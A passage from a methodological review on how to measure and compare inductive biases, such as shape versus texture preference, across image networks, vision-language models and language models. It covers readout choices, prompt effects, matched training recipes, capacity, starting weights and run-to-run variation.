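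Weakening a cue measures how much accuracy a network loses without it, while a conflict test measures which cue determines the network's answer when cues disagree. A network could lose little accuracy without texture, because shape is enough to classify most photographs, and still classify by texture whenever the two conflict. The two tests can therefore rank the same cues differently without either being wrong.

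### From output to answer

An ImageNet network produces a probability for each of 1,000 classes, and there are several ways to convert these into a choice among 16 categories. According to Tartaglini and colleagues, Geirhos and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the classes in each category, while Burgert and colleagues added them. Suppose a picture has the shape of a dog and the texture of an elephant, and the dog category contains 40 classes and the elephant category two. A network gives 1% to each dog class, 30% to one elephant class and 0% to the other. Adding gives 40% for dog and 30% for elephant, so the network's answer counts as shape. Averaging gives 1% for dog and 15% for elephant, so the answer counts as texture.

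A cut-off can also change how far apart models appear. Burgert and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the right category had a total probability above 0.5. They report that the overall pattern hardly changed when they used the more common method of taking the most probable answer. This holds for the order of the models, but not for the distances between them. With local shape disrupted, ConvNeXtV2 was 2.9 percentage points ahead of the ResNet-50 with modern training under the cut-off, and 8.3 points ahead without it. The paper labels the figures as relative accuracy in one table and as plain accuracy in another, but the gap widens on either reading.

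Comparing features, as Tartaglini and colleagues did, avoids these choices and works with unfamiliar objects and untrained networks. Three different measures of feature similarity also gave very similar results. But the method does not show what the network would output, because the final layer may give more weight to some features than to others. It also always produces a choice, even if the features contain no useful information about the object, so an untrained network is needed as a baseline. On the original conflict images, ResNet-50 scored 2% by this method and 22% in the original classification test. Both scores indicate a strong preference for texture, but it would be a mistake to compare two models' scores if they came from different methods.

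An experimenter can compare the probabilities a language model gives to the possible answers, or let the model write and then interpret the text. Comparing probabilities is quick, but it can make a weak preference look like a definite answer. If a model gives 2% to the shape word and 1% to the texture word, the comparison counts as a shape answer, although the model would write something else 97% of the time. Longer answers also usually have lower probabilities, whatever the model's preference, because the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given the parts before it.

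Gavrikov and colleagues studied vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model and can answer questions about pictures. For three of these models, they examined the probability assigned to each answer letter in a multiple-choice question with 16 options. Nearly all the probability was on a single letter, so using the probabilities or the written letter would usually give the same answer. That may not hold for open questions or for other models.

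They also compared the multiple-choice answers with free captions. For the captions, they asked the models for a short description of the image, and a second program found the category whose name was closest in meaning. The average shape score was 61.6% for multiple choice and 63.9% for captions, which suggests that the method hardly matters. For individual models it sometimes did:

| Model | Shape score, multiple choice | Shape score, captions | Shape score, captions that name a category |
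|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL Chat 1.2+ | 61.1% | 61.3% | 62.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 56.0% | 66.2% | 73.6% |

InternVL had the stronger shape preference in the multiple-choice test, while LLaVA-NeXT had the stronger one in the captions. The last column excludes captions that another language model classified as naming none of the 16 categories. These made up 59% of LLaVA-NeXT's captions and 11% of InternVL's. The program still assigned each of them a category, so the usual caption score included many assignments that were little better than guesses.

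The test format can also exclude models from a comparison. Four of the 23 models did not follow the multiple-choice instructions. Two of them had the lowest shape scores in the caption test, at 38% and 39%, so a study that used only multiple choice would have missed the models with the strongest texture preference. Another model, GPT-4V, refused to answer 131 of 1,280 multiple-choice questions. Gavrikov and colleagues note that refusals don't affect the shape score. The formula does exclude refusals, but the score could still be misleading if the model refused more often on images it would otherwise have classified by texture.

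### Prompts that change the preference

The wording of the question can also affect the measured preference. Gavrikov and colleagues replaced their neutral question with "Identify the primary shape in the image" or the same request for texture. Asking for texture usually lowered the shape score, while asking for shape often changed it little. They then used a language model to search for more effective prompts, giving it each prompt's score.

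InternVL Chat 1.1 had a shape score of 68% with the neutral question. The search found prompts that moved the score as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little change in accuracy. That range is almost as wide as the range across the 19 models that could do the multiple-choice test, which scored between 48% and 74% with the neutral question. The search used the test images themselves, so its extremes might not carry over to new images.

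Neutral rewordings had much less effect. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, five versions of the multiple-choice question, including one with only the options, gave scores between 59.2% and 60.2%. Captions were more sensitive to wording. Replacing "Keep your response short" with "Be precise" raised the same model's score from 64.0% to 67.3%, but also raised the share of captions that named no category from 40% to 51%.

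People respond to instructions in a similar way. In the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, people's shape score fell from 96% to roughly 70% when they were told to ignore shape and answer by texture. A comparison between models should therefore use the same neutral wording for every model, preferably in several versions. If the ranking of two models changes between versions, the experiment does not show that either has the stronger preference.

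### Checks before comparing models

An experimenter should measure the preference with at least two readouts, or ways of turning a model's output into an answer. These could be class probabilities and feature similarity for image networks, and multiple choice and free text for language models. The readouts should rank the models in the same order, even if the scores differ. If the order changes, as it did for InternVL and LLaVA-NeXT, the experimenter can only report which model scored higher under each readout.

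A second set of items should present the same two cues in another way. Geirhos and colleagues did this by filling the silhouettes of objects with textures from other categories. The networks' texture preference was weaker on these images, which fits the later finding that background texture matters. A useful pair would have textured backgrounds in one set and white backgrounds in the other, because a difference between models that appears in only one set may have more to do with backgrounds than with objects.

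The models must also be able to do the task when the cues agree. Geirhos and colleagues checked their source pictures with the four networks in their study, but a network added later needs its own check. The 80 images they excluded because the shape and texture came from the same category would make a good control. A network that fails on a bicycle with bicycle texture has trouble with the style of the images, so its answers on the other 1,200 are little evidence of its preference.

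Test items should not be chosen using only one model, because the choice may favor that model. For most of their photographs, Burgert and colleagues took the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. The basic ResNet-50 in their comparison scored 95% on the unaltered photographs, but EfficientNet, another convolutional network, scored only 86%. Keeping only the items that every model gets right is fairer, but it can shrink the test considerably. For example, if five models each fail on a different 10% of the items, only half the items remain.

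Finally, the experimenter should report the numbers of shape, texture and unclassified answers for every model, with refusals counted separately. Readers can then calculate the lowest and highest possible share of shape answers for each model by counting all its unclassified answers as texture or all as shape. If one model's lowest share is above another's highest, their order does not depend on the unclassified answers. This will seldom be true when a third of the answers are unclassified. In that case, the experimenter can repeat the test with only the shape and texture categories as options and see whether the models keep the same order.

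## What to hold constant when comparing architectures

A matched comparison keeps the data, the training recipe and the tuning effort as equal as possible across architectures. The recipe includes the optimiser and its settings, the length of training, and any alterations to the training examples. Without this matching, a difference between two networks may have nothing to do with architecture. For example, a vision transformer might choose shape over texture more often than a convolutional network does, with every readout and every set of images, because the two learned from different photographs, with different optimisers or for different lengths of time. Any of these can change a preference.

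Much of the evidence on images comes from a dispute between 2019 and 2022 over whether transformers rely more on shape than convolutional networks do, and whether they perform better on unusual pictures. Newer models have since replaced most of the models researchers compared then, but the mistakes each side found in the other's comparisons are still easy to make.

### Data

If two networks were trained on different examples, the examples alone may explain a difference in their preferences. Training both on the same data removes that explanation, but a preference produced by the shared data can still be mistaken for an effect of the architecture. The convolutional networks that first showed a preference for texture were all trained on ImageNet, so either convolution or ImageNet could have been responsible.

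Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether convolution makes texture easier to learn than shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, teaching some networks to name the shape and others the texture. If convolution favored texture, the texture task should have needed fewer examples or less time. In the cleanest version, each picture showed a large letter built from small copies of another letter, so the two cues differed only in scale. Both architectures learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned the large letter with less data and in less time. Hermann and colleagues concluded that the texture preference comes mainly from training on ImageNet. Letters are much simpler than photographs, so convolution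 may still have some effect on natural images, but the experiment shows that convolutional networks have no general difficulty with shape.

### Augmentation

Two studies can both train networks on ImageNet but show them different pictures, because most training recipes use augmentation, which randomly alters each picture every time the network sees it. A common form crops a random part of the picture, covering 8% to 100% of its area, and enlarges it to full size. A small crop of a dog may show its fur but not its outline. Hermann and colleagues suspected that random cropping teaches networks to rely on texture, so they trained four architectures with random crops and again with crops from the centre of the picture. The table gives the networks' shape scores on the conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues.

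| Architecture | Random crops | Centre crops |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% |

When AlexNet and ResNet-50 are trained on the same kind of crop, whether random or centre, AlexNet scores about nine points higher. But an AlexNet trained on random crops scores 28.2% and a ResNet-50 trained on centre crops scores 28.4%, so an experimenter who compared those two might conclude that the architectures share a preference.

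The table also shows that matching at one setting may not be enough. Inception-ResNet is 3.6 points ahead of ResNet-50 with random crops and half a point behind with centre crops. The half-point gap could easily be noise, but the 3.6-point lead is gone. The result of a matched comparison applies to the recipe used, and repeating it with a second recipe shows whether the result changes.

Augmentation can matter far more than architecture. Hermann and colleagues added colour distortion, blur and noise to the training pictures of a ResNet-50, excluded the smallest crops, applied the alterations more often and trained for three times as long. Together, these changes raised its shape score by about 43 points, from 19.5% to 62.2%. When they replaced every convolution in a ResNet-50 with local attention and kept the training settings the same, the score was only three points lower (20.2% rather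 than 23.2%).

Differences in data augmentation can also confound comparisons between training objectives. SimCLR trains a network without labels, by teaching it to recognise that two altered copies come from the same picture. A ResNet-50 trained this way had a shape score of 37.0%, against 21.9% for one trained with labels. But SimCLR uses heavy augmentation, and training with labels and the same augmentation gave 40.4%. SimCLR's higher score may therefore come from the augmentation rather than from learning without labels.

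Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size. They pasted four misleading patches of texture onto each test picture. The transformer classified 47.7% of the pictures correctly, and the ResNet only 19.7%. However, the transformer's training recipe included CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training picture into another and so trains the network on similar disturbances. A ResNet-50 also trained with CutMix scored 49.1%.

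### Length of training

Architectures learn at different speeds, so which of two models does better can depend on when training stops. Bencomo and colleagues trained a transformer and a convolutional network, both with random starting weights, to learn concepts from ten labelled pictures. The transformer was ahead after ten training steps, by 67.4% to 63.3%, but the convolutional network was ahead after 200, by 84.2% to 80.7%. Stopping both at ten steps would have given the wrong ranking for fully trained networks.

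Training each network for the same number of steps is fair if the question is what each architecture learns from a fixed amount of training. If the question is what each eventually learns, each network should train until its accuracy on held-out examples stops improving, even if one takes much longer. But preferences may keep changing after that point. In the last stage of the augmentation experiment, Hermann and colleagues extended training from 90 to 270 passes through the data, and the shape score rose from 55.2% to 62.2% while accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly. It is therefore safer to measure the preference at several points in training and compare the curves.

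### Capacity

Capacity is roughly how complicated a function a network can represent. Researchers who compare a small network with a large one can credit the architecture with an advantage that comes from size. Bai and colleagues criticised earlier work for comparing ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, with a transformer that has about 86 million.

But counting weights is a crude way to match capacity. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, give the example of two versions of a large vision transformer, with 307 and 305 million weights. One needs about 15 billion arithmetic operations per picture, while the other needs about 61 billion because it divides the picture into patches half as wide and so has four times as many to process. In a follow-up to the 2021 comparison, *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*,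 Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) matched the networks on operations instead. After changing the building blocks of a ResNet, they widened it and adjusted the number of blocks until it needed close to the same number of operations as DeiT-S.

Neither measure is clearly correct, so it is safest to test several sizes of each architecture. Results from Pinto and colleagues show the risk of not doing so. They tested nine convolutional networks and four transformers on pictures with conflicting shape and texture, and recorded how often each network named the shape.

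| Family | Type | Networks tested | Share of pictures named by shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | Convolutional | 6 | 31.1% to 37.2% |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 3 | 30.6% to 37.0% |
| ViT | Transformer | 2 | 30.8% and 47.2% |
| Swin | Transformer | 2 | 27.0% and 30.1% |

The larger ViT names the shape more often than any of the convolutional networks, by at least ten points, while both Swin models name it less often than all of them. A study that used only one of these transformers would therefore reach a conclusion that depends on which one it chose. The difference between the two ViT models is greater than the range of the convolutional networks. These results come from a single released copy of each model, so some of the variation may come from the training run.

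### Input format

Networks can receive the same information in different forms, and a form may suit one architecture better than another. The concept experiment used 16 possible objects, each with four features such as colour and size. Bencomo and colleagues presented them either as small images or as four-digit binary codes. After ordinary training on five examples, the LSTM and the transformer were almost equally accurate with images, at 71.5% and 71.6%. With the codes, the LSTM did better, scoring 73.4% to the transformer's 70.2%.

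For image networks, input format also includes how the test pictures are prepared. In an appendix, Pinto and colleagues repeat their tests with different preprocessing, which covers steps such as resizing and cropping. The smallest BiT network's accuracy rose from 74.0% to 80.1% on ImageNet, and from 11.0% to 26.9% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are hard for networks to classify. The smaller ViT had scored 24.2% on ImageNet-A with the standard preprocessing, so preparing the pictures differently for each model could have reversed their ranking. Released models often come with their own preprocessing code, so an experimenter who uses each model's default may vary the preprocessing without noticing.

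### Pretrained weights

Many studies fine-tune networks that others have already trained. If those networks were pretrained on different data, the comparison does not hold data constant, and this is harder to notice because the fine-tuning data are the same. Pinto and colleagues criticise one earlier study for comparing transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet, with convolutional networks trained only on the usual version. The convolutional networks could have done worse solely because they were trained on fewer images.

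Their own comparison used models that had all been pretrained on ImageNet-21k. In one experiment they fine-tuned these models on pictures that each combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, for example, so a network could use either part to choose between the two labels. At test time the experimenters replaced one part at random. Every model kept an accuracy of at least 95% when the photographs were randomised, but accuracy fell to between 48% and 53%, about chance, when the digits were. All 13 models, both convolutional networks and transformers, had learned to use the digit.

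Here the shared pretraining makes the agreement more convincing, because pretraining on photographs, if it had any effect, should have made the cars and trucks easier to recognise. In other cases, shared pretraining could produce the agreement. Two architectures pretrained on the same pictures might both acquire a texture bias from them, and a short fine-tuning may not remove it. Training from random weights avoids this problem, but only where the experimenter has the resources for it.

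### Identical settings or equal tuning

A training setting that works well for one architecture can ruin another, so giving every architecture identical settings can distort a comparison. Bai and colleagues met this problem when they trained a transformer, DeiT-S, and a convolutional network, ResNet-50, on adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes. When each network was trained with an optimiser and augmentation suited to its type, DeiT-S classified 40.3% of attacked pictures correctly and ResNet-50 classified 32.3%. DeiT-S dropped to 31.9% with the convolutional recipe, and ResNet-50 failed to train at all with the transformer's optimiser.

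Identical settings would therefore have given a tie with one training recipe and an easy win for the transformer with the other. Neither result would have reliably shown how the architectures compare, even though the settings matched.

One option is to give each architecture an equal tuning budget. The experimenter tries the same number of settings for each, over ranges that are reasonable for that architecture, and keeps the best. This prevents the false conclusion that an architecture cannot do something when nobody has found the right learning rate for it. But the person who chooses the ranges can favour one side. Researchers also start with better guesses for an architecture they have used for years, so 20 trials may find better settings for it than for a new one.

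Bai and colleagues tried both approaches in training without adversarial examples. They trained ResNet-50 with its usual recipe, then with DeiT-S's, and then searched for a better recipe by changing the learning-rate schedule, optimiser and augmentation. The table shows accuracy on three sets of images and an error score on ImageNet-C, which contains images degraded by fog, blur and other kinds of damage. Stylized-ImageNet keeps the shapes of objects but replaces their textures.

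| Network and recipe | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (error) | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S recipe | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

The transformer, DeiT-S, stayed ahead of ResNet-50 on all the unusual pictures, and the paper concludes that differences in training recipe are not the key to the gap. That is right about which model leads but understates the effect of tuning. On Stylized-ImageNet the gap was 4.7 points with the usual recipes, 4.8 with identical recipes and 2.2 with ResNet-50's best recipe. The best recipe thus removed more than half the gap, and the gap on ImageNet-C shrank by a similar proportion. The transformer's remaining lead is more convincing because the search favoured ResNet-50.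 The researchers chose ResNet-50's best recipe by its results on these same unusual pictures and did no comparable search for DeiT-S.

In a study of preferences, the experimenter should choose settings by accuracy on ordinary held-out items, without using the diagnostic items. Otherwise the search might find settings that produce the preference the experimenter hoped for. Tuning for accuracy may still indirectly select networks that rely on texture, because Hermann and colleagues found that changing the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) moved ImageNet accuracy and the shape score in opposite directions.

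Pinto and colleagues argue that making the training as similar as possible can put one architecture family or the other at a disadvantage, so they compare released models with their standard recipes. This comparison helps a person choose a model, but it can't identify the reason for a difference, because the architecture and the recipe vary together. For a claim about inductive bias, the most useful design reports results both with identical settings and with equal tuning effort for each architecture. If the two results agree, the choice between the methods matters little. If they disagree, the preference depends on the combination of architecture and recipe, and the experimenter should say so.

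### Matching on accuracy

Bai and colleagues chose ResNet-50 and DeiT-S partly because they reached almost the same ImageNet accuracy after 100 passes through the data. Transformers usually train for longer, so the researchers repeated the comparison with 300 passes, after which DeiT-S reached 79.9% and ResNet-50 reached 78.1%. Bai and colleagues considered this unfair to ResNet-50 and replaced it with ResNet-101, which scored 80.2% but has about twice as many weights as DeiT-S. The change reduced the transformer's lead from 10.4 points to 1.6 on ImageNet-A and from 5.6 points to 3.2 on Stylized-ImageNet.

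It is not obvious whether the comparison is fairer with or without matching the models on accuracy. Without matching, the transformer may do better on unusual pictures only because it is better at recognising objects in general. But accuracy, unlike the optimiser or the dataset, is a result of training and depends partly on the architecture. If some feature of transformers helps with both ordinary and unusual pictures, matching on accuracy removes part of the effect the experimenter wants to measure. Matching also means that model size or training time is no longer held constant, because the weaker architecture has to be larger or train for longer to catch up.

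Correcting the scores for accuracy afterwards doesn't solve the problem either, because the sign of the correction depends on which networks the experimenter uses to calculate it. Hermann and colleagues found that, among 16 architectures trained with the same settings, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have higher shape scores. But when they kept the architecture fixed and changed the augmentation, accuracy fell as the shape score rose.

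It makes sense to report comparisons matched on size and training as well as comparisons matched on accuracy, because they answer different questions. Training equally sized networks in the same way shows the overall effect of changing the architecture. Matching on accuracy shows whether networks that are equally good at the ordinary task still differ on unusual items. With a small ambiguous training set, one experiment can often do both, because every architecture may be able to reach nearly perfect accuracy on ordinary items. The experimenter can then set a minimum accuracy in advance and exclude runs that fall below it, since a network that hasn't learned the training task hasn't learned either of the rival rules. The results should include the number of excluded runs, because if an architecture fails in half its runs, the successful ones may be unusual.

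### Which part of the architecture is responsible

A well-matched comparison can show that two architectures differ without showing why, because each architecture combines many design choices. In the adversarial results described above, for example, ResNet-50 used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, while DeiT-S used a smoother function called GELU. When Bai and colleagues put GELU into ResNet-50, its accuracy on attacked pictures rose from 32.3% to 40.3%, the same as DeiT-S's. The choice of function was therefore enough to explain the gap, without appealing to differences between attention and convolution.

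They did attribute the transformer's lead on the other unusual pictures to attention, and had some evidence. A hybrid of a small ResNet and a small transformer did better than ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, and training ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-S did not close the gap. But transformers and ResNets also differ in other ways, and Wang and colleagues tried three of these in convolutional networks without adding attention. They split the picture into separate patches of 16 by 16 pixels, enlarged the filters, and removed some of the layers that rescale or transform the signal.

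| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 9.9% |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 16.2% |
| Modified ResNet before the three changes | 79.7% | 10.6% |
| The same, reading patches | 78.5% | 17.0% |
| The same, with all three changes | 79.4% | 18.6% |

All of these networks used the training recipe developed for DeiT-S, the transformer, so the settings did not favor the convolutional networks. Processing the image in patches was enough on its own for a convolutional network to beat the transformer on Stylized-ImageNet, although it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about a point. With all three changes, the convolutional network also beat the transformer on sketches, on artistic renderings of objects and, by half a point, on damaged images. Three runs with different seeds gave similar results.

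The 2021 study was therefore probably right that the architecture mattered but wrong about which part. This doesn't show that attention has no effect, since a network may have several ways to become robust. Isolating the effect of attention requires a comparison in which only the attention changes. Hermann and colleagues made such a comparison by replacing convolution with attention, and the shape score barely changed.

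The same caution applies to the 2025 results of Burgert and colleagues. They didn't match training recipes across architectures, and modern training alone closed much of the gap between ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

### Sentences and trees

The experiments by McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) on English questions avoid several of these difficulties. The researchers trained every network on the same ambiguous sentences and varied parts of the architecture instead of only comparing finished models. They also included a second grammatical task. Only the tree-shaped architecture favoured the hierarchical rule on both tasks, so with one task they could have credited another feature with a general preference for hierarchy.

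Tree-shaped networks raise a version of the input-format problem. These networks combine words in the order given by a tree, which might group "the cat that can swim" into one phrase. If the experimenter supplies the correct tree with each sentence, the network has information that a word-by-word network must work out. Its preference for the hierarchical rule then comes from both the architecture and the extra information. Giving the other networks the same grouping, perhaps as brackets in the text, would help to separate the two. However, brackets can also introduce a new rival rule, as they did in Wilson and Frank's bracketed strings.

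The training objective also needs to be held constant, because it can determine whether a transformer generalises hierarchically. If one study trains a transformer to turn statements into questions and another trains an LSTM to predict the next word, a difference in the rules they learn could come from the objective alone.

### Architecture and starting weights

Even with all these controls, a network must start training from particular weights, usually small random numbers, so the usual comparison is between architectures combined with random starting weights. Bencomo and colleagues tested how much the starting weights matter by adjusting them through meta-learning.

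Their method, Meta-SGD, works on many small tasks in turn. For each task, the network takes one training step from its current starting weights θ, using a few labelled examples:

θ′ = θ − α ⊙ ∇L(θ)

Here L is the error on those examples, ∇L gives the direction in which changing each weight would increase that error, and α holds a separate step size for each weight. The method then measures the error of the new weights θ′ on other examples from the same task, and adjusts θ and α to reduce it. After thousands of tasks, one step from θ is enough to learn a new task of the same kind fairly well.

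The table shows the accuracy of four architectures after learning a new concept from five pictures. The multilayer perceptron is the simplest, with every unit in one layer connected to every unit in the next.

| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Meta-learned start, 1 step |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 63.5% | 82.3% |
| Convolutional | 71.7% | 84.2% |
| LSTM | 71.5% | 84.9% |
| Transformer | 71.6% | 85.8% |

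The gap between the best and worst architectures fell from 8.2 points with a random start to 3.5. Each architecture gained between 12 and 19 points, which is more than the original gap. For these concepts, then, the architecture does not determine how well a network generalises from a few examples, and very different architectures can acquire a similar ability.

The result is weaker evidence that the architecture is unimportant, because the tuned starting weights contain what the network learned from thousands of related concepts and are therefore partly a product of training data. On this reading, the experiment shows that enough shared training can make up for a difference in architecture.

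The narrower range may also partly reflect a limit on accuracy that all the networks were approaching, since five examples often fit several concepts and no learner could always be right. Measured by relative error, the architectures hardly moved closer together. The worst made 1.29 times as many errors as the best with a random start, and 1.25 times as many with a meta-learned one.

The tuning was also uneven. The experimenters chose each network's size by its results after meta-learning, then reused those sizes for ordinary training, with one learning rate for all architectures. Tuning sizes and learning rates for ordinary training might have made the range across architectures smaller even without meta-learning.

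More importantly for questions about preferences, these figures measure only accuracy. The experiment had no diagnostic items, so it cannot show whether meta-learning gave the architectures the same preference or only the same success rate.

On harder tasks the architectures stayed further apart. In one, the networks had to tell 20 handwritten characters apart after seeing five examples of each. Accuracy ranged from 8.3% for the LSTM to 73.6% for the convolutional network after ordinary training, and from 26.0% to 94.9% after meta-learning, so the range grew slightly. The transformer improved enormously, from 11.9% to 89.6%. But when meta-learning used only ancient alphabets, the transformer reached just 55.4% on the test alphabets, below the multilayer perceptron's 60.1%, while the convolutional network still reached 89.8%. The architecture affected how well the tuning carried over to unfamiliar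 scripts. (Some of the other figures are puzzling. After meta-learning on five European alphabets, two of the architectures had exactly the same accuracy, to three decimal places, as after meta-learning on the full set.)

A task in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, showed an even clearer difference. The networks were trained on cycles of up to 20 and then tested on cycles of 21 to 40. With 20 examples in image form, the LSTM had the smallest error on the familiar cycles and the largest on the new ones. The architectures' errors on the new cycles differed in size, but all were very large, so none of the networks had learned the general rule.

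These results mean that claims from comparisons that start from random weights should mention that starting point. Such an experiment can support the claim that transformers trained from random weights prefer shape. It can't support the broader claim that transformers prefer shape, because that also covers transformers with weights tuned or pretrained in other ways, which may behave quite differently.

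### Untrained networks as a baseline

Testing a network before training shows how much of a preference was present at the start. Its output layer is still random, so the experimenter compares features instead, as in the tests where a network chooses the object most similar to an anchor. If a trained network chooses shape 70% of the time and an untrained copy does so 33% of the time, which is chance in a three-way choice, training produced the preference. If the untrained copy already chooses shape 68% of the time, the pictures or the architecture may account for nearly all of the preference.

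*Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* reports this baseline for two architectures. An untrained multilayer perceptron matched objects by shape 35% of the time, by colour 33% and by texture 32%. The untrained convolutional network mentioned earlier slightly preferred colour over shape and rarely matched by texture. This difference can't be attributed to convolution alone, because the two networks also received different inputs. The perceptron's input was 60 binary values, 20 each for shape, colour and texture, so it favoured no cue. The convolutional network's input was images with a separate channel for texture. Comparisons between untrained networks therefore need the same controls as comparisons between trained ones.

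The baseline measures how similarly a network with random weights represents two pictures, whereas inductive bias concerns which solution a network learns when several fit the training data. In this study the two agreed, since the convolutional network slightly favoured colour before training and also learned a colour preference from less data, but they can differ. The untrained ResNet-50 that favoured shape in the first experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues was probably responding to overlapping pixels, which is weak evidence of what the architecture would learn.

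Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, in *Neural Redshift*, use untrained networks in another way, which does not depend on a particular set of test pictures. They give a network random weights and two input numbers, and calculate its output for every point on a grid. The result is a greyscale image of the function that the network computes. A smooth image means a simple function, and a finely patterned one a complex function. To measure this, they break the image down into waves and take the average frequency k, weighted by the strength f̃(k) of each wave:

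complexity = Σ k f̃(k) / Σ f̃(k)

With ReLU activations, nearly all networks with random weights computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With other activation functions, such as tanh or a sine wave, complexity rose sharply with both. Connections that skip a layer lowered complexity, multiplying signals together raised it, and layer width had no effect. The same changes had broadly similar effects on text generated by an untrained copy of GPT-2, an early language model. "Transformer" and "multilayer perceptron" may therefore be too coarse as labels for comparing biases, because changing one component of either can affect its bias considerably.

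Teney and colleagues found that training did not erase these differences between untrained networks. They trained small networks on pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a band of colour, either of which predicted the right answer, then tested them on pictures where only one cue was still informative. They made the untrained network's function simpler or more complex by multiplying the input to each tanh, Gaussian or sine activation function by a constant. Networks that started out simple relied on the colour. Those that started with intermediate complexity made the most use of the digit, which is harder to recognise, and accuracy on the digit fell at higher complexities. Measuring complexity before training therefore gave some indication of which cue a network would learn.

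Complexity is only a rough indication of how a network will behave. Some networks with apparently suitable complexity still failed on a related task, and two networks with equal complexity can produce very different patterns. Most of the experiments used small networks and artificial data, so it is uncertain how well the relationship holds for large models trained on photographs or text.

Teney and colleagues took an architecture that favours simple functions, gave it starting weights that made it compute a complex one, and trained it normally. It did not end up with a complex solution. Bencomo and colleagues found that starting weights can outweigh the architecture, but they used meta-learning to select weights from which one training step would lead to a good answer. Teney and colleagues' starting weights had no such property, and their network went through ordinary training. Whether starting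 weights override an architecture's bias probably depends on how they were chosen and how long training continues, so an experimenter who uses anything other than standard random weights should test an untrained copy of the network with those same weights.

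## How many training runs to compare, and what to vary between them

If an experimenter trains two architectures once each, with the same data, recipe and tuning effort, a difference in preference between the two networks could still come from either the architectures or the seeds. The two results alone can't show which, so each architecture needs several runs. The number of runs depends on the question, and the claims the runs can support depend on what varies between them.

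### Sources of variation

A seed controls choices such as the initial weights, data order, augmentation and dropout, but runs with the same seed can still differ because of the arithmetic on graphics processors. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, by Summers and Dinneen, measures this effect for one software library. In one test, the output of a single operation varied by 0.003%, and switching to the repeatable mode reduced speed by about 15%. According to *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2021), researchers had studied the noise from such hardware and software much less than the random choices in the training algorithm.

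With fine-tuned networks there is a further decision, because the experimenter can repeat the fine-tuning, the pretraining or both.

| What changes between runs | What stays the same | What the runs support a claim about |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Data order and augmentation | Different starting points, with that order of data |
| Data order or augmentation | Initial weights | Training from that one starting point |
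| Hardware arithmetic | All seeds | Whether repeating a run gives the same result |
| Fine-tuning seed | The pretrained network | Fine-tuning that particular network |
| Pretraining seed | The fine-tuning seed | The pretraining procedure, followed by that one fine-tuning seed |
| All of these | The training procedure | The training procedure |

Supporting a claim about an inductive bias usually requires training runs that differ in every source of variation. For networks trained from random weights, this takes no more computing time than varying one source. Holding a source fixed is useful mainly for studying the sources themselves.

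### One changed bit

For each source of variation, Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks while holding the other sources constant. The networks were 14-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, and they reached about 90% accuracy. In 100 further runs, Summers and Dinneen changed one bit of a single initial weight, choosing a different weight each time.

| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy | Test pictures on which two networks disagreed |
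|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 points | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| Library arithmetic | 0.22 points | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 points | 10.7% |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 points | 10.6% |

Varying all the sources of variation together produced no more disagreement than varying one, so the sources don't each add their own share of disagreement. Changing a single bit was enough to produce the full variation in predictions and about four-fifths of the variation in accuracy. The pattern was the same for a small language model, where two networks disagreed on 17.4% of predictions when everything varied and on 17.7% when only one bit did.

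On MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, changing one bit produced only about half the usual disagreement (0.30% against 0.56%). In linear models, which have no hidden layer, it changed no predictions, but adding one hidden layer brought the instability back.

Summers and Dinneen also trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data before letting a source of variation differ. The final accuracies varied nearly as much as if the runs had differed from the start. But they measured accuracy on ordinary test pictures, and a network could settle its preference between two cues early and keep it while its other answers continue to change. Branching many runs from one partly trained network would therefore save time but support claims only about that network.

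### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen gave the best-known demonstration that runs can match on a standard test but differ on diagnostic items. They fine-tuned one released copy of the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the network must classify whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. All the runs started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

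On the standard test, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two networks gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions, and on 72% of the questions either all 100 were right or all 100 were wrong.

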